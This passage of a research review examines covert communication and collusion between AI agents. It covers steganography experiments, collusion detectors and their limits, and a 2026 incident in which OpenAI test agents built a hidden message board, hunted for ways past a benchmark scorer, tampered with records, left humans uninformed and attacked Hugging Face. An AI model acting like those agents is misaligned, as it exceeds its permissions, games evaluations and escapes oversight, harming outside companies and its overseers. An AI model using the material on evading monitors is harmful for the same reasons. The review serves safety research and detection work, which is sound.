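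The second experiment was closer to real work. The sender, a security company's agent, knew which of four network connections was malicious and had to keep this confidential. It wrote a one-sentence update based on a fixed public report, and the receiver, a customer's agent, chose one connection to block. The team scored a point if the receiver blocked the malicious connection, and the sender saw which one the receiver had blocked. A monitor could reject any message before delivery, and a rejected message counted as a failure. Each sender model played ten games of 60 rounds, always with Sol as both the receiver and the monitor.

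The table shows the results of 16 final checks per game. In one control, the researchers replaced the sender's message with the same standard reply for every secret. In the other, they kept the message but removed the receiver's history.

| Sender | Secret recovered | With a standard reply | Without the receiver's history | Messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 27.5% | 26.2% | 100% |
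| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 20.6% | 26.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 21.2% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 25.6% | 30.6% | 10.0% |

The controls show that the secret reached the receiver through the messages and that the receiver needed its history to interpret them. In another test with Sol, the researchers swapped in a message that the sender had written for a different secret. The receiver followed the replacement in all 160 decisions, which rules out parallel behaviour as the explanation.

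A receiver without its history is in effect the equally capable outsider that Anwar and colleagues use for comparison. With Sol as sender, the messages improved the experienced receiver's accuracy by about 71 points over the standard reply and the inexperienced receiver's by about 1 point over chance. The difference, roughly 70 points, is the steganographic gap, so nearly all the useful information depended on shared experience.

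Results varied widely between models. Opus's average combines three games in which a channel formed and seven in which none did. Sonnet's 3.8% is below chance because the monitor rejected nearly all its final messages, so we can infer little from it about what the receiver would have learned if they had arrived. Sonnet passed on the value in the first experiment, which had no monitor. Sonnet's results with Sol as receiver ranged from 49% to 65% across three sets of 30 games, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

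Dineen and colleagues suggest that recent models may have crossed a capability threshold. This fits their results, since Sol was the most capable model they tested and Luna did much worse. But every receiver in the second experiment ran on Sol, and the two senders that succeeded reliably were Sol and a model from the same family. These senders may have done well partly because related models tend to make the same choices. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of capability, although Luna's failure shows that belonging to the same family was not enough.

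#### What the channel depended on

Further learning depended on feedback. The researchers continued 20 of the Sol games from round 8, once with feedback and once without. By round 24, recovery had risen from 54% to 88% with feedback, but only to 58% without it.

The receiver's history mattered more than the sender's. When the researchers cleared the sender's history throughout a set of games in the first experiment, recovery fell from 94.7% to 38.8%, still above chance. When they cleared the receiver's, it fell to 24.7%. Lampson's rule against memory, however, applies to the program that holds the secret, which here was the sender. Removing only old entries would not have helped much, since in the second experiment a receiver that kept just the last 8 of its 60 rounds still recovered 95.6% of Sol's secrets.

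In separate tests that openly permitted signalling, senders and receivers that had never interacted matched certain sets of messages to values in the same way. Such shared expectations, or focal points, can serve as a code that agents don't have to establish first. When the researchers gave the sender a code that contradicted one of these expectations, the receiver got every answer wrong at first, but feedback had corrected its answers by round eight.

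Paraphrasing messages disrupted an established channel much more than it prevented new ones from forming. When another copy of Sol paraphrased the final messages, recovery fell from 98.8% to 45%. In three new games with paraphrasing from the start, the agents still learned to communicate, and recovery reached 75% in one and 87.5% in the other two. Some of the paraphrases also changed facts, so paraphrasing can introduce semantic drift.

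### From a small game to deployed agents

In these games the sender is told to keep a secret, but the team scores only when the receiver identifies it. The result may therefore show only that a score can outweigh a request for confidentiality. The games are also unusually easy to learn from, because there are only four secrets and feedback arrives after every round. In the second experiment the public report also never changes, so the receiver needs to attend only to the wording of each message.

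The study's own results partly support this objection. In 30 games with Sonnet as sender and Sol as receiver, the researchers replaced the true scores with scores drawn from earlier rounds, so that the feedback no longer depended on the current guess. Recovery was 24%, compared with 53% with true scores. The researchers also developed the second experiment from an earlier version of the confidential task, in which Sol agents formed a channel in only 2 of 20 games. The 98.8% figure therefore describes one favourable setting and is a poor estimate of how often agents leak.

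However, varying the public report does not seem to be enough to prevent a channel. In another early study, the report varied independently of the secret, and all seven pairs of Sol agents still formed a channel. Those agents had permission to signal, so the study does not show that agents would form a channel against instructions.

An agent's reward can depend on a secret even when the job is well designed. Dineen and colleagues describe two agents coordinating an evacuation. One has classified intelligence about enemy positions, and the other plans the routes but is not allowed to see that intelligence. Everyone wants the evacuation to succeed, and the intelligence would help. Agents from different companies are in a similar position whenever they share a goal and one holds confidential information that would help reach it.

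Nakamura and colleagues' experiment avoids part of the objection because they did not instruct the agents to collude. But they supplied the secret channel themselves, so their result shows what agents do with one but not whether they would create one. The agents also often failed to act on their plans, which is a reason not to treat every suspicious conversation as a successful conspiracy.

Millen recalls that computer security researchers could demonstrate older covert channels "in captivity" but long had no public answer to whether anyone had used them "in the wild", until the cryptographer Bob Morris told a workshop, "Yes." For language-model agents, the OpenAI incident answers that question only for readable messages in an unapproved place. The evidence for secrets hidden in ordinary wording still comes from experiments.

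The experiments indicate that the risk of a covert channel is greatest when two agents deal with each other repeatedly across a confidentiality boundary, remember earlier exchanges, and soon learn whether their joint decision was right, and when the secret would improve that decision. Removing the receiver's history stopped the channel in the tests, but in real work it would also remove what the agent had legitimately learned about its partner. An operator could instead avoid giving both agents a score that depends on the secret, but this is hard when the secret bears directly on their shared task.

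## The message board that OpenAI's agents built in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. Each was supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to communicate or to attack anyone.

Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the company's systems and its response from April to July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and wrote, mostly between July 7 and 13. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

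### Impossible tasks and a shared store

The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a secret string. Some of the flaws turned out not to allow this, so those tasks couldn't be solved as intended. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI had allowed them more reasoning.

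The agents had no direct internet connection, so OpenAI supplied the software packages they needed through Artifactory, a program that stores copies of packages. Many agents used the same Artifactory installation, and until July they also shared one set of credentials. As METR explains, Artifactory is not designed to stop its users from communicating through it, and an agent could notice what others were fetching. Agents built the first board with the access OpenAI had given them, so they did not need to break into anything.

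Training probably contributed too. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this to improvised channels when the tool was off. In one training run for the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but more serious violations, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

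### From the first notes to a second board

On May 12, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to add their own. By May 26, information from the board had helped agents reach the internet, and a month later agents gained administrator control of the store. The agents' heavy use made the store fail late on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day and had a rebuilt version without the old messages running on July 6.

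Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack*, drew on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in early August and reported that the company discovered the messages and shut the operation down. According to the later technical report, however, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise in early July that there was a message board, or why it mattered. The rebuild seems to have removed the board mostly as a side effect of repairing a security breach.

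Testing resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents were leaving messages again. OpenAI had withdrawn the shared credentials, but the new method needed only the permissions for installing packages. The research model had trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI thinks this probably made using the store to leave messages more obvious to it.

At least two boards appeared that day. The agent that started the larger one had worked on its task for hours, decided the task was impossible, and posted a request for ideas. According to METR, the agent did not know a board already existed. Deleting the messages had therefore done little to prevent new boards while the impossible tasks, the shared store and the models' habits remained.

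### How the agents divided the work

Within three hours of the first post, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

Agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They didn't submit them, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI was not running that check, and METR believes that agents could have submitted the answers and received perfect scores. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to get past the check. Nobody had planted the belief that it existed, but agents that arrived later picked it up from the board and started from it. The founder, for example, passed it on in its handover to a new agent.

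That new agent arrived about ten hours after the board began, with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. It took over the founder's notes and became the main organiser, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments delegated parts of them to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced to this organiser. Any agent could write to any other on the board, as in a fully connected group, but a few coordinators acted as hubs.

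The agents also developed rules that let an agent own a piece of shared work, ask others to hold off changing it, or veto a proposal. When the owner of one shared file went silent, another agent announced a countdown, heard no objection and took over. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step before going ahead. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published the keys needed to check their signatures, though one agent seems to have trusted a signed message without checking it.

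Some of the work required agents to risk failing their own tasks. Coordinators recruited agents that were nearly out of budget to try experiments that could end their runs, and pressed those that hesitated. One agent was reluctant to give up its very large remaining budget, but then concluded, "Sacrifice rational." METR judges that the group reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached, even in a long run. But the group never found a general way past the scorer during the period METR studied, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

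The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, another confirmed it, and hundreds left other projects to join. Agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

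### Why newcomers joined

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Agents that found the board while the attack was under way joined very quickly. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each:

| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
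| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment or division of work | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, but the gap between the first row and the fourth is large. Most agents seem to have joined because the attack looked useful, and only a quarter because another agent had given them a job.

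This makes the case hard to classify as prompt infection. Agents read text that no operator had approved, adopted its aims and passed them to others, and METR notes that they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. But there was no attacker, and most agents had their own reasons to take part. The process is closer to the persuasion that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied. Their warning against requests to pass something on might not have stopped an agent that read about the attack and decided that joining would help.

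The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One noted that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Objections occasionally had an effect. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea after a veto on ethical grounds.

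None of the agents told a person. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. A few raised the matter on the board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. Operators could help by giving agents a clear way to contact a person, but agents that do not think of reporting would not use it.

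### What OpenAI noticed

People at OpenAI saw signs of the problem several times before they connected it with Hugging Face.

| Date | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The technical report mentions no action |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents using the store as a message board and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
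| July 5 | Responders investigating the failed store found that agents had taken control of it | They rebuilt the store, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert reported unusual account activity | They began stopping the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The internal team knew about the board in May, and the responders knew in June. Eight days after the June alert, the leaders of incident response still did not understand what the agents had been doing. The company had the information, but it had not reached the people who needed it to decide whether to resume testing.

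The June decision stands out most because responders had already traced the activity to the benchmark and identified the message board, and the attack on Hugging Face was still two weeks away. The responders may have thought that agents in a cybersecurity test were doing roughly what the test required. OpenAI does not explain the advice, but concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

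The second board ran for 11 days before the alert on July 19 about a new intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Agents running on a different research model had found material that earlier agents left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. A message board can thus work as a shared memory, keeping what one group of agents learned available to others after the first group has stopped running.

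Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that he did not understand why leading AI companies weren't analysing their agents' logs, a practice he called "101 of agent monitoring".

### Where the two accounts differ

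OpenAI argues that communication between agents is not a problem in itself. This is reasonable, since Martin's 1,000 agents at Anthropic also coordinated through a shared database. But those agents were working on one job, and their operator had set up the database for them. OpenAI was testing what each agent could do alone on a separate task, so the agents spoiled the test by helping each other, even before anyone attacked an outside company.

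OpenAI also says the agents were looking for solutions online, a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. METR classified 100 agents and found that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. If that is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main reason for the attack. Reward hacking also does not easily explain why some agents gave up their own chance of a good score to help others. OpenAI's other explanation, that training in teamwork had generalised too far, fits this behaviour better.

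OpenAI also claims that the safeguards in its products would have caught the incident. It had turned off the filters for dangerous cybersecurity work so that the tests would measure the models' full abilities. When it later repeated the benchmark with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested.

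These results come from preliminary experiments done after the event, and they measure attacks more than communication. If the reduction applied equally to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain. That would probably prevent an attack on this scale, but in July one agent was enough to start a board and one was enough to find the way in. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It expanded that monitoring after studying this incident, so the incident is not an independent test of it. A warning also has little value if the people who receive it let the run continue, as they did after the alert on June 27.

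METR did not assess the safeguards, though it thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, which left out the first board and the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. The company could remove confidential material from the report, but METR states that it removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the text notes this. METR received free use of OpenAI's models but no payment. It acknowledges that its wish for companies to keep inviting outside investigators influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions.

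The evidence has weaknesses. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small falsified entries, which agents had inserted while testing ways to tamper with their records.

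The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because METR had a nearly complete copy of the main board and could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in its set. METR's findings about the agents' motives, and about how rarely they tried to deceive people, depend much more on the AI readers' judgement.

### Was the board covert?

One agent that found the board called it a "covert mailbox among agents". People could read the messages, so a board was covert only while its overseers did not know about it. An internal team saw the first board in late May, but the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about it. The second was covert until OpenAI investigated the alert on July 19. METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people, although agents often tried to get around automated security checks.

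The messages were legible but hard for outsiders to understand, because they were in compressed English full of task numbers and private terms. "Poisoned", for example, described an agent that had already seen the answer to its task and therefore expected the scorer to reject it. METR's investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The transcripts allowed them to correct the mistake, which someone who saw only the board could easily have made and never noticed. Other agents often seemed to understand a short message at once, perhaps because they ran on the same model and had similar tasks.

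### Deployed systems and later findings

The incident shows that current agents can organise themselves on a large scale without anyone planning it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the behaviour was not limited to one experimental model, although Sol too was running with reduced safeguards. The incident does not show how often agents in ordinary products would build such a channel, because OpenAI had removed safeguards, launched agents in enormous numbers, and given some of them budgets far beyond what its products allow. Most of the agents also ran on a model that the public never used.

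Some of the causes also exist outside tests. Companies accidentally give agents broken or impossible tasks, and agents often share storage that nobody thinks of as a way to communicate. The agent that wrote the first note, in May, was missing a protein file and did not have a hacking task. METR also cites reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards.

After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment and restricted the agents' network access. It is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event. It is also writing rules on when to escalate warning signs, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and defining who can stop a run. These last two changes respond most directly to what went wrong in June. *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face* (Сизов, 2026),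 a Ukrainian news report from August, adds that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that time.

A wider review has since found more cases. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties about its models' activity during training and testing. Some agents had bypassed access controls, and others had posted material on outside websites, which OpenAI calls "agent spam". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the July attack remains the most severe case of this kind the company has identified, but the review was still under way in September.

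In November, OpenAI said it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. According to the article, the incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

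## Whether covert channels can be detected

METR's investigators mistook an agent's name for a project stage, and corrected the mistake only because they also had the transcripts. A monitor that checks messages as agents send them usually has less information. If the agents signal through ordinary wording, the messages do not even contain an odd term to prompt a closer check.

### The argument against reading one message at a time

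The argument that a monitor reading agents' messages will miss covert channels has three premises. First, what a message conveys depends on what its receiver already knows. Second, the monitor may not know the same things. Third, a sender can word the same content in several ways, so its choice of wording can carry a signal. If all three are true, the monitor can understand every sentence of a message and still miss what it conveys to the receiver.

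It is hard to dispute that a message's usefulness depends on what the receiver knows. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a French text, which is useless to a reader who knows only English, however much information it contains. In tests by Dineen and colleagues, receivers could hardly interpret the sender's messages without their own history of earlier rounds.

The operator can sometimes give the monitor this knowledge by sharing the receiver's whole history, including the scores. If the receiver learned a code from that history, a monitor running on the same model could in principle learn it too. But the history is not enough if the agents agreed on the code somewhere the monitor cannot observe, or if one of them belongs to a company that keeps its records private.

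An experiment in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) suggests how much a monitor misses when it has no access to a private channel. Committees of three to eight agents discussed a case in public for four rounds and then voted between two options, only one of which the evidence supported. In 1,000 runs, some members had secret instructions to steer the vote toward the unsupported option, and they usually had a private channel to plan in. In 57% of these runs, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote.

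Mohsin and Rahman then built a classifier that was given the option every member had argued for in every round. It caught 5% of the collusion attempts when its threshold was set to allow false alarms in 1% of runs without collusion. They treat this as an upper limit for any reader of the public discussion, but a language model that read the same discussion caught 25%, presumably because it also used cues such as tone. Both monitors had the full public record and still missed most of the collusion. Attempts that left no public trace usually failed, and they made up only 19% of the successful attempts.

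### How much a choice of wording can carry

A sender that can choose among n equivalent wordings of a message can convey at most log₂ n bits through its choice. It reaches that limit only if it uses all n equally often and the receiver can always tell which one it sent.

Suppose the reader in the annual-report example can write each of six sentences in four equally natural ways. Its notes then have 4⁶ = 4,096 possible versions, and its choice among them can carry up to 12 bits, enough to identify one price out of 4,096. If the operator replaces the notes with a form for six figures that software checks against the report, only one version is correct, so the choice of version can carry only log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

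The number of possible messages also limits how often a receiver can identify the secret. With n possible messages and K equally likely secrets, even the best receiver is right at most n/K of the time, because it can give only one answer to each message. If the reader may send only "yes" or "no" and there are four possible prices, the summariser can be right at most half the time, compared with a quarter by guessing. With 1,000 possible prices, the limit is 0.2%, compared with 0.1%. A strict format therefore protects a long secret well but does little to protect a short one, such as whether the company is for sale at all, which a single "yes" or "no" can reveal.

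The limit on how much agents can hide also rises with every message. Two yes-or-no answers have four combinations, enough to identify one of four prices, so an operator who relies on strict formats also has to cap the number of messages.

A sender can signal through its choice of facts as well as its wording. If it may report any three of ten equally relevant facts, it has 120 possible selections, which can carry up to 6.9 bits, and every selection is true. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, considers a choice among true statements the hardest kind of signal to find, because it leaves few traces in the language. A sender can also signal through timing and tool use, though tools that accept only structured input leave less room for this than tools that accept free text.

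### What different methods need

The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that checking each message separately is not enough. A monitor can also examine the agents' actions, their internal activity or their behaviour over many runs. Nakamura and colleagues measure who gains from the agents' choices, while Anwar and colleagues measure how much a message helps different readers. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, examine the models' internal activity. Ghanem proposes a method for agents with different owners.

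| Method | What the operator needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing agents' gains and losses | Their choices, a way to score them, and a list of suspects | The suspects' advantage over the other agents |
| Comparing two readers of a message | The receiver, and an equally capable agent that the operator trusts | The receiver's extra benefit from the message |
| Probing internal activity | Access to the inside of every agent's model | A suspicion score for each agent or group |
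| Analysing outside behaviour | Messages, tool calls and timing from many runs | An alarm at a chosen rate of false alarms |

### Judging agents by what they do

Nakamura and colleagues tested agents that had to allocate software tasks, transfer hospital patients or schedule meetings. Each agent's choice earned part of the group's score. They define an agent's regret as the reward it gave up by not making its best choice, with everyone else's choices held fixed. The advantage of a suspected coalition is then

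advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the suspects.

A positive value means that the suspects came closer to their best possible outcome than the others did.

When two agents had a secret channel but no instruction to collude, their advantage rose in 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence on its own, because if the channel had no effect and a rise was as likely as a fall, 11 or more models would show a rise about 32% of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models. A rise in 15 or more would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

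However, the collusion score from a judge model that read the messages rose by at least one point on a scale of 0 to 5 for only 2 of the 19 models without the instruction, compared with 15 with it. The correlation between the judge's scores and the measured advantage was weak and slightly negative both with and without the instruction, so a monitor that used only the scores would flag different agents than one that used only the advantage.

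Agents can also collude without changing the group's total score. In the hospital task, some coalitions were told to benefit themselves without reducing the total. When they included the agent that controlled shared resources, the group performed about as well as it did without collusion, while the coalition usually gained an advantage. Checking overall performance would not have revealed the collusion. Comparing the coalition with the other agents usually would have, but the investigator would already need to know which agents to suspect.

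Comparing two readers also relies on actions. Anwar and colleagues argue that agents hide information to achieve something, so it must eventually affect what the receiver does. Their measure could therefore reveal a signal in a message that is statistically identical to innocent text. But an operator would find nothing by running the test before the receiver had any use for the hidden information.

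The operator also has to compare the receiver's decisions with and without the message, which is rarely possible when another company runs the receiver. In experiments by Anwar and colleagues, the measured gap varied systematically with how strong the encoding was and how capable the monitor was. Those experiments were on hidden reasoning in language models, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that work together over time.

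### Looking inside the models

Rose and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of agents in committees of four. Two agents in each committee had instructions to collude. The probes gave each agent a suspicion score, and the researchers compared five ways to judge a whole group. One takes the highest score, for example, and another ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' internal activity is.

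Most results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On familiar committee tasks, the AUROC was 1.00 for all four open models tested.

The probes also detected unfamiliar hidden signals. In a blackjack game, one agent kept track of the cards and signalled the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. The two agreed in private on a new signalling system for each of 20 sequences of hands. The best of the five methods for each model still reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude models that read the transcripts could not separate the colluding games from the honest ones without examples. With examples, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20.

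Detection worked less well on new kinds of task, such as code review and news framing, where the best AUROC for each model ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. With Llama 3.1, which had the highest score, the best method caught only 38% of collusion at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Performance on these tasks also fell in larger groups. With Qwen3, the best AUROC dropped from 0.88 with four agents to between 0.64 and 0.74 with eight, depending on how many colluded.

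An operator might not achieve even these results, because Rose and colleagues identified the best method after seeing the scores. With Qwen3, the similarity-based method was perfect on the card game but did no better than chance on the new tasks. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the methods' scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99 on the card game alone. There were also few honest games. A detector that raises no false alarms in 20 honest games could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

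#### What a probe responds to

Mohsin and Rahman raise the more basic objection that a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction to collude, since every colluder in the training data had that instruction and no honest agent did. To test this, they added agents that received the same instruction along with a note saying they had decided to refuse. The published method could not tell the colluders from the refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46.

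The researchers then trained a better probe, including agents that refused to collude among its honest examples. It caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. When they removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' contexts and scored the same public messages again, AUROC fell to 0.61. The probe had relied mostly on the instruction and the private messages rather than on the agents' behavior.

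Removing the instruction also gives the probe an unusual input, which might explain part of the fall. To check, Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and could choose whether to join. This probe still had an AUROC of 0.73 after the same removal, so the models' activity contains some information about the decision itself. But it caught only 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and training it on more examples did not help.

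A probe that detects instructions is still useful when the operator cannot see the instruction, for instance after a prompt injection. It may also detect a goal that no prompt mentions. Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents to collude without an instruction, and the better probe ranked them above honest agents almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. But at its existing threshold, it flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups as well as every colluding one. An operator would have to reset the threshold for the new agents before relying on its alarms.

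Agents that know about a probe are harder to catch. The probe caught 87% of attempts without a warning, 71% when agents were warned that a monitor was reading their internal activity, and 55% when they were told to avoid detection. Resetting the probe's threshold recovered much of the loss. Training agents to avoid the probe would be a harder test, which the researchers did not run.

Collusion that nobody requested is even harder to detect. Rose and colleagues used a setting devised by Shi and colleagues (2026), in which two agents approve or reject each other's work but a software fault prevents them from sending enough information to check it. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the other's work anyway. The five detection methods had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.73. A judge model found open talk of collusion in only two of the 229 rounds.

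Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on runs that Shi and colleagues had released and found that it did no better than chance. A simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 because the agents in those runs colluded openly. The same kind of collusion may therefore be obvious in one set of transcripts and nearly absent from another. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of their agents may have shown poor judgement instead of colluding.

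### Agents with different owners

Companies whose agents trade with each other cannot inspect each other's models, so Ghanem's detector uses only what an outsider can observe. In Ghanem's example, suppliers' agents bid for contracts, and some have secretly agreed on who should win each round. Every bid looks reasonable, but over many rounds, features of one agent's bids may predict which company wins.

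The detector estimates this dependence as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one variable gives no information about the other. It compares the estimate with the value after shuffling the agents' identities, and adds evidence from wording, timing and tool calls. It then sets its threshold using runs without collusion. Dependence can also have causes other than collusion, such as a price change that every bidder reacts to, so the threshold is reliable only if those runs resemble the market the detector will monitor.

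The figures in the paper's results tables are placeholders for experiments still to be run, so the detector has no measured accuracy. The firmer contribution is a limit on what any detector can achieve from the same observations. Let α be the false-alarm rate, and let ε measure how much the observations differ statistically between honest and colluding agents. Then

share of collusion caught ≤ α + √(ε/2).

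If ε is 0.005, the second term is 0.05, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% can catch at most 6% of collusion. If ε is zero, the detector does no better than raising alarms at random.

Ghanem concludes that some channels are too slow for any outside observer to detect. This is true for a fixed amount of evidence, but a monitor can combine evidence from many rounds. If 100 independent rounds each contribute 0.005 to ε, the total is 0.5 and the limit rises to 51%. A detector may not reach that limit, but a slow channel that keeps working the same way leaves more evidence over time. The agents may still finish sending their message before a monitor has enough evidence to detect the channel.

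This limit is compatible with Anwar and colleagues' claim about undetectable messages. The text alone may be identical to innocent text, so ε is zero for a monitor that sees only the text. If the monitor also sees the secret and the receiver's decision, the three together can still differ from honest behaviour.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose a company monitors a million pairs of agents, and one pair in 10,000 colludes. Its detector catches 95% of colluding pairs and flags 1% of honest ones. It therefore flags 95 of the 100 colluding pairs and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest pairs. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are correct.

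The company could then apply a second test of the same accuracy to the flagged pairs. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the second clears 99% of the false alarms and loses only 5% of the true ones:

| Tests that a pair must fail | Colluding pairs flagged, of 100 | Honest pairs flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 90 | 100 | 47% |
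| Three | 86 | 1 | 99% |

The improvement depends on the two tests making independent mistakes. If the second test also flags half of the honest pairs that the first wrongly flagged, about 5,000 false alarms remain and only 1.8% of alarms are correct. Two probes could easily share mistakes. When Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt a published detector that looks for unusual internal activity, it flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that were coordinating in private for honest reasons. A better second test would use different evidence, such as whether the receiver's decision changes when the operator replaces the message.

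Real detectors are less accurate than the hypothetical one. If one pair of agents in 10,000 colluded, and the probe that Mohsin and Rahman trained on agents' free choices had a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 2.3% would be correct, but the probe would catch only 24% of collusion.

The company can also test only the pairs of agents that deal with each other repeatedly across a confidentiality boundary. If one in 100 of these pairs colludes, 49% of the invented detector's alarms would be correct after a single test. This improves the alarms' accuracy about as much as a second test would, but it misses any collusion between other pairs.

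Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate that independently checks an honest pair every day has a 26% chance of flagging the pair at least once in 30 days. Rose and colleagues describe a monitor that limits this risk. It starts with a value of 1 and, after each check, multiplies it by a number representing the new evidence. This number must be scaled so that, for honest agents, its average is at most 1, whatever the earlier results. The chance that the running product ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. To keep the overall false-alarm rate to at most 1%, the monitor raises an alarm only when the product reaches 100.

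They leave large-scale tests of this procedure to later work. The procedure also depends on knowing how honest agents behave, and their behavior can change with the task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee votes and code review without adjusting its threshold, its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. A correct alarm helps only if someone acts on it, and no one acted on the June alert at OpenAI.

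### Finding a channel, reading it and proving intent

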